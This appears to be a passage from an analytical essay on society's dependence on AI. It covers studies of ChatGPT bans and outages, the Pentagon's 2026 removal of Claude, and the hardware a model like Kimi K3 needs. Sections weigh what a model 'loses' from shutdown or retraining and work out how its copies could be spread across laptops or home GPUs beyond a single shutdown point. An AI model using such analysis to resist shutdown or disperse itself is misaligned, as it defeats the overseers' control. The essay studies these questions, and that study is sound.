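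If the cutoff accounts for only part of Krebs's gap, the cost was probably below 4.3% and may well have been within the predicted range. The method did well, but conditions favored it. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, points out that such predictions assume the government lets high prices lead people to use less. An AI provider short of computing capacity might instead serve its largest contracts first, however much a small hospital was willing to pay.

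Germany also lost one gas supplier, not its whole gas supply. Between July 2022 and March 2023, the missing Russian gas was equal to 41% of Germany's earlier consumption, and extra imports from other countries made up 33%. Consumption fell by only about 20%. A user who loses one AI provider is in a similar position, unlike a user who loses all AI. Switching models can be harder than switching gas suppliers, though, because Norwegian gas burns in the same furnace while a different model may need weeks of testing. Germany had also stored gas for the winter, but a hospital can't store AI answers about patients who haven't arrived yet.

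Moll and colleagues' explanation of why industry leaders expected disaster also applies to AI. A manager who sees no way to run a particular process without gas is often right about that process, but the economy can still adjust because customers buy from another supplier or use a different product. Replacement also gets easier with time. Switching a glass furnace from gas to oil overnight is probably impossible, but German industry did it within months. Similarly, a head nurse may be right that her department can't work without its software this week, even if the region's hospitals together could cope without it within a year.

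### What happened when people lost ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 and lifted the ban four weeks later. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) tracks more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compares users in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban began and the four after.

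Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of what Italians produced. Italians did close fewer issues, which are logged bugs and requests. The chance that a user closed one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of about 1.4%. Without ChatGPT, users with newer accounts became about 2 percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, from an average of 23%, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes. The researchers suspect that inexperienced programmers had been losing time on wrong answers that they couldn't recognize as wrong.

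In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the same ban over 16 weeks with 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal. They found that Italians' output, measured as new projects, saved code changes and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% during the ban. Among the newest quarter of users, output fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. More experienced users showed no significant drop. Italians also took up 8.4% fewer programming languages that were new to them, although this result is statistically weaker.

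The longer period doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues estimate a 7.9% fall in the first week alone. The choice of measure doesn't resolve it either. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether someone was active on a given day, which could miss a programmer who was active every day but did less, but they report similar results from counting actions. The studies also disagree about which alternatives were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Italians could still use Claude and Google's Bard, while Bonabi and colleagues give later European launch dates for both. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, stayed available throughout. Searches for software that hides a user's location also jumped, so some people in the "banned" group probably kept using ChatGPT.

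Both studies cover a 2023 chatbot that few people had used for more than four months. They are useful as history and as a warning that studying a ban on one product measures only the loss of that product, minus what people recovered by using substitutes. Neither comes close to measuring what programmers would lose now that AI agents write much of their code.

Financial markets offer shorter tests, because traders lose access to ChatGPT during outages. Cheng, Lin and Zhao studied these outages in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (2025). Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng teaches. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found that Italian financial analysts issued fewer earnings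 forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

Less trading isn't necessarily a loss to the public. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* found that prices absorbed information more slowly during outages, which is a real loss. But its model also allows for traders who use the same AI and make the same mistakes. Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, uses outages to study whether AI makes small investors trade as a herd. If it does, an outage might make the market slightly worse at pricing shares but slightly safer.

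Most public data on the 2026 outages are counts of complaints. Users filed 314,996 problem reports about Claude on the tracking site Downdetector in the first quarter, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026). That number rises when service gets worse, but also when more people use Claude. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* reported a startup founder's claim that Silicon Valley's productivity dropped by 90% after Claude broke down on February 24. That claim is anecdotal, and a brief outage is a poor guide to a long one because people can do other work, such as answering email, until the service returns.

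### People who won't work without AI

As people come to rely on AI, researchers have more trouble finding participants willing to work without it. METR (2026), an organization that studies what AI systems can do, learned this while repeating an experiment on experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly selected the ones they could use AI for. In the first experiment, in the first half of 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The second began that August with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Returning programmers finished 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

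METR doesn't trust the second set of numbers, mainly because they leave out the people and tasks that losing AI would have affected most. More programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away. Still, the programmers were being offered pay to do tasks they chose themselves, so the refusals are some evidence that they expected to lose a lot by working without AI.

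In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten volunteers in South Korea, all frequent users of language models, to do without them for four working days. The volunteers wrote in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use a model. They put off some tasks until the study was over, dropped others and accepted lower quality in their writing. One worked overtime. Several found asking colleagues for help embarrassing, although two of them got better help that way than from AI. Participants also said they understood their work better and felt more strongly that it was their own.

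The study is too small to estimate an average loss, but it shows why output during an outage is hard to interpret. If someone postpones a task from Tuesday to the following Monday, output falls on Tuesday and rises on Monday, but no work is lost. If the outage lasts a month, the same task may miss its deadline. Counting output also misses declines in quality, such as emails written in worse English.

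Economists often value free services by asking how much money a person would accept to go without them for a period such as a month. This captures benefits that spending figures miss. The ten volunteers accepted about $48 for four days, which also covered the diary and an interview. But one said she would have refused if a coding assignment had been due that week, so her price depended heavily on the date. A survey about a typical month will miss most of what a supplier could gain by timing a disconnection for the worst month.

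Adding up individual answers also gives the wrong total when everyone loses AI at once. Participants in the Korean study felt at a disadvantage because everybody else still had AI. If all their competitors lost it too, that disadvantage would disappear. Other losses would be worse, because the colleague who might have helped, or the bank handling the payroll, would be struggling without AI at the same time.

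### Why adoption gains are a poor guide to removal losses

The easiest way to estimate what people would lose is to measure what they gained and assume they would lose the same amount. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides some of the best estimates of those gains. Using data from more than 100,000 GitHub users, it matches many programmers who adopted AI tools with similarly active ones from a year earlier. Programmers who had adopted every type of tool, including agents that work on their own, saved 180% more code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases, meaning finished versions for people to use.

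The gains shrink because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next, so extra code is worth little without more reviewing. They also found more new apps in four large app stores, but no increase in how much people used them.

Reversing these gains would reduce code changes by 64% (from an index of 280 back to 100) but releases by only 23%. A company that measures its output in code changes would therefore expect a much larger loss than one that measures it in releases. If the extra apps have almost no users, the public might barely notice the loss at first.

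This assumes that programmers can go back to where they started. Quispe (2026), in *Coding Beyond Your Training*, followed 5,838 programmers and found that those who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used on average 0.83 more programming languages a month. Some of them presumably now maintain code they couldn't have written alone. If they lose the agent, they lose the extra output but still have to maintain that code. Their skills may also fade. If the drop among the Polish colonoscopy doctors came from lost practice, a clinic that removed the tool would do worse than it did before installing it.

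Some differences would make the loss from removing AI smaller than the gain measured when people adopt it. Early adopters tend to be people who expect to benefit, while a ban also affects users who gain nothing from the tool or would be better off without it, as Kreitmeir and Raschky found for newer programmers in 2023. A company that loses AI also keeps the software it has already built, so if a tool helped it find a hundred old bugs, it keeps that one-time gain.

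Demirer and colleagues measured a period when people still reviewed most of the work, but that human bottleneck can move. If AI takes over reviewing and releasing too, the gains from adoption should get closer to the 180%, and suddenly removing AI would leave people to run stages of production that nobody has run for years. The loss would then depend less on how much AI had added than on how much of the process people could still do.

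### What operators and models lose

An operator loses the revenue it misses, minus any costs it can avoid, plus the future revenue from customers who don't return. If it spends 90 to earn 100, shutting down loses it 10 if it can avoid all its costs and 100 if it can avoid none. Missed revenue is therefore a fair measure of the loss from a short outage, when few costs can be avoided, but it overstates the loss from a permanent closure unless the operator has signed long contracts, as Anthropic has with its hosts.

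A host's loss depends on how widely AI use stops. If one operator fails, the host can rent the machines to another, possibly at a good price, but if people stop using AI altogether, its accelerators are worth far less for anything else. An operator's employees also use its model, so the company loses some of its ability to write and fix software at the same time as its income.

The model itself could lose at least three things. The first is running time, naturally measured as the number of copies multiplied by the hours they run. The second is influence, such as how many decisions use the model's output, and competitors may take that over during a shutdown. The third is whatever goals the model has now, which retraining could change.

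A model's loss of running time and loss of goals can move in opposite directions. Storing its weights for a month stops it from running but leaves its goals unchanged, while retraining it overnight barely interrupts it but may replace its goals. Switching to a new version might increase the hours that "Claude" runs while ending the use of the old weights. So any figure for what "the model" loses depends on whether that means one conversation, one set of weights or a product line.

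Under Baldwin's test, who loses more also depends on whether the model cares about running. An operator can count exactly how many hours of running time the model loses without knowing whether those hours matter to it. What the model says about this is weak evidence, because training shapes its answers.

The operator's and the hospital's losses can be roughly compared in money, although a million dollars matters more to a small hospital than to a large company, and part of the hospital's loss is harm to patients. Neither loss can be converted into hours of an AI system's running time or changes to its goals. Bargaining theory partly avoids this problem, because two parties can use Nash's rule to reach a deal without comparing how much each would suffer. But claiming that people depend on AI more than AI depends on people requires choosing a common unit. One possible unit is output, which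 Ajeya Cotra uses in her parity threshold, the point at which removing AI from a sector would hurt the sector more than removing people.

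## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

Between late February and early October 2026, the US Defense Department removed Claude from its systems, including some it was using in military operations against Iran. The department missed its own deadline by about five weeks, even though it had months to prepare, a very large budget and several suppliers eager to replace Anthropic.

### Where the department used Claude

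In November 2024, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Palantir, which makes data software for armies and intelligence agencies, announced that they would offer Claude in a cloud certified for classified work, according to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, and a contract worth up to $200 million followed in July 2025, Reuters reported in a story carried by Air Force Times. For a time, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on those networks. In the last week of February 2026, Elon Musk's xAI became the second supplier to get clearance, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

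The Pentagon's best-known use of Claude was in the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sensors into one picture and helps with targeting. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described Claude as deeply integrated into Maven, which runs on Amazon's cloud. Department staff also used Claude to search large datasets and Claude Code to write software.

Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that Claude worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. Some uses went beyond chat, since Reuters found developers who had built agents to sift data. But people still had to act on Claude's output before any force was used, which should have made Claude easier to remove than a system that acts on its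 own.

### The dispute over permitted uses

Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) summarized the argument for Anthropic's position, which was that surveillance law doesn't anticipate AI. The Pentagon can already collect extensive personal information, such as social media posts and gun permits, and AI could make that information much more powerful. PBS reported that Anthropic also said the Pentagon's proposed compromise contained legal language that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will.

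Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the department, replied that federal law and Pentagon policy already forbid both uses, and that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing". If he was right about the law, the exceptions would have ruled out little that the department could otherwise do. Its stronger objection was to letting a supplier decide what they covered, possibly in the middle of an operation. Anthropic builds some of its restrictions into the model, and these had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once, according to the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority also wrote that the two sides had recently disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing operation overseas. In February, however, an Anthropic spokesperson said that none of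 the usage questions the company had discussed with the department related to current operations.

Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes an official who conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly and said other companies were "just behind" in specialized government uses. So the department knew it depended on Anthropic when it chose to break with the company.

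On February 27 President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to do so. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was declaring the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for suppliers from hostile countries. In a post quoted by Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026), he wrote that American troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, the day after Trump's order. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on March 3 and made the designation public two days later, "effective immediately" (Fortune, 2026).

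Hegseth's post treats the two exceptions as the first of many demands, which may explain why the department refused them even at a loss.

### What removal required

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple, and the magazine reported that it takes minutes. Nearly all the work of removing Claude involved what the Pentagon and its contractors had built around it.

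Any replacement for Claude first had to pass security reviews. One contractor told Reuters that recertifying the affected systems could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certification can take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said on March 17 that it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that in June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems.

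Palantir also had to rebuild parts of Maven. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that it used many prompts and workflows (series of automated steps) that developers had created with Claude Code. A prompt tuned to one model may work badly on another, so someone has to retest each one. Developers elsewhere in the department stood to lose the agents they had made. In the meantime, some staff went back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel.

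Users also had to relearn their tools. Every model makes characteristic mistakes, and people who use one for months learn which answers to double-check. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. If so, the people who had adapted best to Claude would have the most to unlearn, and serious errors would be most likely just after the switch.

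### Resistance from users

Many users didn't want to switch. An IT contractor told Reuters that career technology staff hated the order because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The contractor also called Claude the best model and said xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A Pentagon technologist described colleagues who were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. Another official said staff were complying because nobody wanted to end a career over it.

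Some of the delay came from doubt that the removal would be permanent. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly because he or she expected the government and Anthropic to settle before the deadline. Contractors wondered whether to commit to a new supplier or to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. The seven months therefore reflect more than the time needed for the technical work. A department whose staff all wanted to stop using Claude, and believed the decision was final, would probably have finished sooner.

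The Marine Corps was quicker to commit. Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that it had decided by March 20 not to use Claude in Maven.

### How the department judged the replacements

By September officials were describing the change as an improvement. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than either (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whichever company made it. In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

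Both men had reasons to say so, since Michael had led the failed talks and Palantir sells Maven to the department. Neither offered test results. The comparison may also have been uneven, because the department had little reason to keep updating a model it was removing. But the IT contractors who praised Claude in the spring had an interest too, because they would have to do the work. Rivals that were "just behind" in February could plausibly have caught up by September, since new models come out every few weeks.

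One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems could be done in 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official blamed the software around the models. GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform, didn't let users build agents or connect a model to their email. Restoring Claude to the platform would not have fixed that, so the time difference doesn't show a large loss from removing Claude.

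### When the department stopped using Claude

On September 10 Michael said that about 90% of the move was complete and the rest would be finished by the end of the month. He didn't say what the 90% was a percentage of. BFM.ru's *Пентагон попрощается с Anthropic к концу сентября*, a Russian news report, had given the same figure on August 26. Either the remaining work was going slowly or 90% was a rough guess on both dates.

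A Pentagon official told the BBC on October 5 that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, about seven months after the order. Genbeta, which summarizes the BBC's report, notes that nobody had explained why the removal ran past the end of August. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the same report, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. That is plausible, but the slow-rolling could also have caused it.

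The BBC's sources also contradict Michael's September 10 statement that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". According to Genbeta, Claude was still inside Maven after the deadline. Former officials and contractors, most anonymous, told the BBC that the department used Claude until late September for research and intelligence analysis and in operations against Iran.

Michael's figure is consistent with some use of Claude in September, so the accounts conflict only about where it was used. Both could be right if Palantir had switched most Maven users to another model while some older workflows still called Claude. No public evidence settles the question. It matters because Maven was probably the hardest system to change. The change took a few months, in wartime, if Michael is right, or about seven months if the BBC's sources are. Either would be well under Saunders's 12 to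 18 months. As with German industry and Russian gas, people close to the work seem to have overestimated how long adjustment would take.

### Where the courts left the designation

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, which led to two court cases with opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the measures before her. She ruled that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude but may not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or forbid contractors to do unrelated business with it, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process beforehand, according to a CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). A senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the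 blacklisting a week later, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026).

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. That designation rests on a 2018 law that defines supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. The majority accepted that a supplier's safety restrictions could create such a risk. It raised the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while the wording Congress used indicates different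 threats.

The designation under the 2018 law therefore still stands, and it lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear it. Even if Anthropic won completely, the department would not have to use Claude again, since Judge Lin also left it free to choose another supplier.

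### Dependence on one provider and dependence on AI

The department replaced Claude with similar models, so the episode measures how much it depended on Anthropic. It says very little about how much the department depends on AI. The two can differ enormously. Let $V_C$ be the yearly value of some work done with Claude, $V_R$ its value with the best rival model, $V_0$ its value with no AI, and $S$ the one-time cost of switching to the rival. Then

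$$\text{first-year loss of the provider}=V_C-V_R+S$$

$$\text{yearly loss of all AI}=V_C-V_0$$

Suppose the work is worth 100 a year with Claude, 95 with the rival ($V_R$) and 40 without AI ($V_0$), and switching to the rival causes a one-time loss of 15. Losing Claude then lowers the value by 20 in the first year and 5 a year after that. Losing all AI lowers it by 60 a year, plus the loss from returning to older methods, until people get better at them. If Michael is right that the replacements are better, $V_R$ is above 100 and the department eventually gains from the change, but $V_0$ could still be 40, or even 10. The only evidence of $V_0$ comes from the staff who went back to Excel, and nobody has published how much slower they were.

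The department probably came to depend more on AI even as it stopped depending on Anthropic. It responded to its reliance on one model by buying several. One official told Vincent that staff must run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

Having several suppliers protects a customer only if they don't all withhold the same thing. OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to allow any lawful use. But on the day of Trump's order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's limits. Scientific American reports that OpenAI later added restrictions on surveillance to its own Pentagon deal after a backlash. If every leading company had insisted on both exceptions, the department would have had to accept them, use weaker models, or force a company to comply. The department's choice would then have depended much more on $V_0$ than on $V_R$.

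The episode also doesn't show how sensitive the department was to a sudden loss of Claude, because Claude kept working for months while the department prepared to do without it. A sudden cutoff on February 28, the first day of the war, might have done far more damage than the planned removal. Anthropic's leverage would have been greatest then, but using it to cut off access would have confirmed Hegseth's complaint about being held hostage.

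That leverage belonged to Anthropic. Claude sometimes refused tasks, but by the court's account those refusals came from restrictions that Anthropic had built in, and the model made no requests on its own behalf. Anthropic used its position to defend two contract terms and lost the contract, a loss it could afford, according to PBS. The designation was a much greater threat. Anthropic says it has cost the company billions of dollars in business, many times the $200 million that the contract could have paid.

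Few customers have the Pentagon's power over a supplier. A hospital can't order other organizations to stop buying from a company, or get several of the world's leading AI developers to compete to replace it. The hospital might find the technical work of switching easier, though, because its software doesn't need military certification. The Pentagon removed Claude only in the sense that it stopped sending it work. The model kept running for Anthropic's other customers, on machines the order didn't cover.

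## The hardware a frontier model needs and how widely it can be spread

Stopping a model everywhere, and not just for one customer, would require reaching every machine it runs on. That is easier if only a few places can run it, and the number of such places depends on the hardware one copy needs.

Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, so the arithmetic here uses Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot put the weights online in July 2026, and outside groups have measured how fast the model runs. It was also close to the best models of its time, though *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's launch announcement, reports that it trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol overall.

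K3 reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The Moonshot AI *Kimi K3* model card lists 93 layers and 896 experts per layer, of which 16 process each token. As a result, only 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights) are active at a time.

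### Memory for the weights

A byte is 8 bits, so the memory that the weights take up is

$$\text{bytes}=\frac{\text{parameters}\times\text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights, so its 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 TB. But Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, downloaded the files and found that they took up 1.56 TB.

The extra 0.16 TB comes from parts of the model that take more than 4 bits per parameter. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a breakdown of the published settings, the 4-bit format applies to the experts that the model chooses among, and each group of 32 weights shares a scaling factor. That factor takes 8 bits, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight. Each expert has three tables of 3,584 by 3,072 parameters, or about 33 million. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, the experts have 2.72 trillion parameters, which take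 1.45 TB at 4.25 bits each. *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026) gives the model's total parameter count as 2.78 trillion, which leaves about 57 billion for the rest of the model. At 16 bits each, these add 0.11 TB, for a total of 1.56 TB.

All of the model's weights have to be quickly accessible, because the next token may need different experts. Eight Nvidia B200 chips with 192 GB each hold 1,536 GB, which is 25 GB too little for the weights alone. Eight B300 chips with 288 GB each hold 2,304 GB. vLLM is a widely used program for serving models, and its *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says that K3 can barely fit on one eight-chip B300 machine and needs at least 16 B200s. Older H100 chips have 80 GB each, so K3 would need at least 20 of them.

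### Memory for the conversation

A model also stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed, so that it doesn't have to repeat the work for every new token. In most models, this storage grows in every layer as the conversation gets longer. *Kimi K3*, a technical walkthrough by the makers of SGLang, another serving program, explains that K3's storage grows in only 24 layers, by about 27 KB per token on each chip. The other 69 layers keep a fixed-size record and overwrite it as the conversation continues. That record takes about 54 MB per conversation on each chip when eight chips share the work.

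The longest conversation K3 accepts is about a million tokens, which takes 27 GB on each chip. If all 93 layers used memory the way 24 of them do, it would take about 105 GB. On a B300, the weights occupy about 195 of the 288 GB. vLLM's sample settings let it use 90% of the memory, which leaves 64 GB per chip for conversations, enough for two of the maximum length or about 200 of 10,000 tokens each. One such machine could probably serve an emergency department, but it couldn't serve a national hospital chain.

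### What limits the speed

To produce a token, the chips have to read every active parameter from memory. For K3, that means about 114 GB of parameters that every token uses and about 26 GB of experts, or 140 GB in total. A user on the programmers' forum Hacker News gives nearly the same figures. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory, therefore sets a ceiling for a single user:

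$$\text{tokens per second}\le\frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per token}}$$

A B300 chip reads about 8 TB per second from memory, so eight of them read about 64 TB per second, enough for at most about 460 tokens per second. vLLM reached 111 tokens per second in a test on eight chips of this generation. Using 16 chips doubles the limit, but the measured speed rose only to 118 tokens per second.

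The links between the chips are a large part of the reason. Chips that share the work of each layer usually have to combine their results twice per layer, or 186 times per token. At 111 tokens per second, each token takes 9 milliseconds, but reading the memory takes only about 2. Most of the rest goes to communication and other overhead, which adding more chips doesn't reduce. Engineers can avoid some of this delay by using a small draft model that predicts the next few tokens, which K3 then checks in one pass. This raised vLLM's speeds to 331 tokens per second on eight chips and 370 on 16.

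Serving many users at once is far more efficient than serving one, because the chips can read a parameter once and apply it to every user's tokens. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports about 113 tokens per second for a single user, and 2,633 per second on each chip for a system serving many users. If the single user had eight chips, each chip produced about 14 tokens per second, so sharing increased the output per chip nearly 190 times.

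A copy of K3 needs at least eight chips to run at normal speed, but Moonshot's launch announcement recommends 64 or more accelerators joined by very fast links, because larger groups linked this way serve the model more efficiently. vLLM's *Kimi K3* setup guide also calls for several machines to handle production traffic.

An eight-chip B300 machine draws about 14 kilowatts, as much as a dozen average American homes, and 64 chips draw about 110 kilowatts, not counting cooling. When the eight-chip machine runs at full power for a single user, each token takes about 126 joules. With many users, each token takes less than one joule. A copy of the model also needs replacement parts over time, but its immediate requirements are modest by industrial standards, and many office buildings already draw this much electricity.

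### A copy on a laptop

A computer without enough memory can keep the weights on a disk and read what it needs for each token. If it had to read all 140 GB at 5 GB per second, a reasonable speed for a good drive, each token would take 28 seconds. A 20-token sentence would take more than nine minutes.

Hobbyists have done much better by keeping in memory the part of the model that every token uses and reading only the experts from disk. Willison (2026) described this method in March, when one user had already run an earlier trillion-parameter Kimi model on a laptop with 96 GB of memory. K3 was soon running on a laptop with 64 GB. In *The WASTE inference engine*, Bambini shows it answering a question about the capital of Italy in 16 tokens, which took 49 seconds, or about 3 seconds per token.

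The laptop version differs somewhat from the published model because the developers shrank it by storing the experts at 3 bits per weight. A reviewer on Moonshot AI's page at Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, reports an error of about 19% in those weights. In the same discussion, the developers say that a slower external drive raises the time to 13 seconds per token.

Another developer left the experts at their published precision and spread them over four fast drives attached to a laptop with 128 GB of memory. In a Hacker News discussion, the developer reports generating one token per second. The machine needed 6.3 minutes to read a 512-token prompt before answering. The developer uses it for non-urgent reports, which take 30 to 40 minutes every morning.

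There are options between a laptop and a data center. One user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page proposes 16 small desktop AI computers, costing a little over $100,000 and drawing about 2.5 kilowatts. Another suggests a used server with 1.5 TB of ordinary memory, costing $6,000 to $9,000, and expects 3 to 6 tokens per second. Neither is a measurement, but the server's speed is at least plausible, since it would require reading 420 to 840 GB of memory per second, which a large server can do.

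### Fifty graphics cards in fifty homes

Dispersal means running copies or parts of a model on many machines with different owners. In the extreme case, no owner has a complete copy. A top gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, so K3's weights would just fit on 50 of them, with 39 GB left over for conversations.

Suppose each card is in a different home and holds about two layers, and a message takes 50 milliseconds to get from one home to the next. Every token has to pass through all 50 cards in order before the first card can start on the next token. If $n$ is the number of cards, the time per token is about

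$$T\approx n\,(t_{\text{delay}}+t_{\text{send}}+t_{\text{compute}})$$

The delays alone add up to 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 seconds per token, which limits the speed to 0.4 tokens per second. Computing adds less than a tenth of a second across all the cards, so faster cards would hardly help. If the cards instead shared the work of every layer, as chips in a data center do, they would combine results 186 times per token and the delays would total at least 9.3 seconds.

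Sending the data also takes time. SGLang explains that K3's later layers use saved summaries from earlier ones, which must be sent along with the token. By the end, these summaries amount to nine sets of 7,168 numbers, or about 129 KB at 16 bits each. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second needs another 52 milliseconds to send that, which doubles the delay on the last few steps. At that speed, uploading the data for a 10,000-token prompt would take almost nine minutes.

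The cards could work on several conversations at once, each at a different point in the chain. But at that upload speed, the last links can pass on only about 19 tokens per second, so all 50 cards together could produce no more than that. Eight chips in a data center could produce about 21,000 tokens per second at LMSYS's rate.

A chain of cards also stops when any one of them does. If each card is available 99% of the time and they fail independently, all 50 are available only 60% of the time. At 95% each, that falls to 8%. Keeping a spare for every card would raise it to 88%, but would require another 50 cards. Even then, when a card drops out, its share of the stored conversation is lost, and the others have to rebuild that share before they can continue.

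The table compares how long K3 would take to write 20,000 tokens. A hard problem could plausibly require that many because the model reasons at length before it answers.

| Where the copy runs | Tokens per second, one user | Time for 20,000 tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 GB laptop, experts at 3 bits | 0.32 | 17 hours | Bambini |
| 50 home graphics cards, 50 ms apart | 0.4 at most | 14 hours | Calculated above |
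| 128 GB laptop with four drives | 1 | 5.6 hours | Hacker News |
| Eight B300-class chips | 111 | 3 minutes | vLLM |
| The same with a draft model | 331 | 1 minute | vLLM |

A single laptop with enough drives runs a model of this size faster than 50 graphics cards scattered around the country. The main problem is the delay caused by the distance between the cards, and the same cards would be much faster in one building with fast links. Splitting a single copy among strangers is therefore a poor way to spread such a model. Putting whole copies in many places avoids these delays, but each place then needs the full set of hardware.

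### Spreading a smaller or older model

A model that fits on one card avoids both problems, but it is weaker. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2025 that a single top gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks.

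Larger open models are closer to the frontier. Since January 2026, the best models with public weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with a gap in score similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published in June, adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. These figures predate K3, which may have narrowed the gap.

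A four-month lag may matter little to a hospital that only needs good triage advice. It matters more in a contest between models, such as when one finds security holes that the other has to fix. A model that spread onto home computers would also fall further behind every month unless someone kept training it or gave it newer weights.

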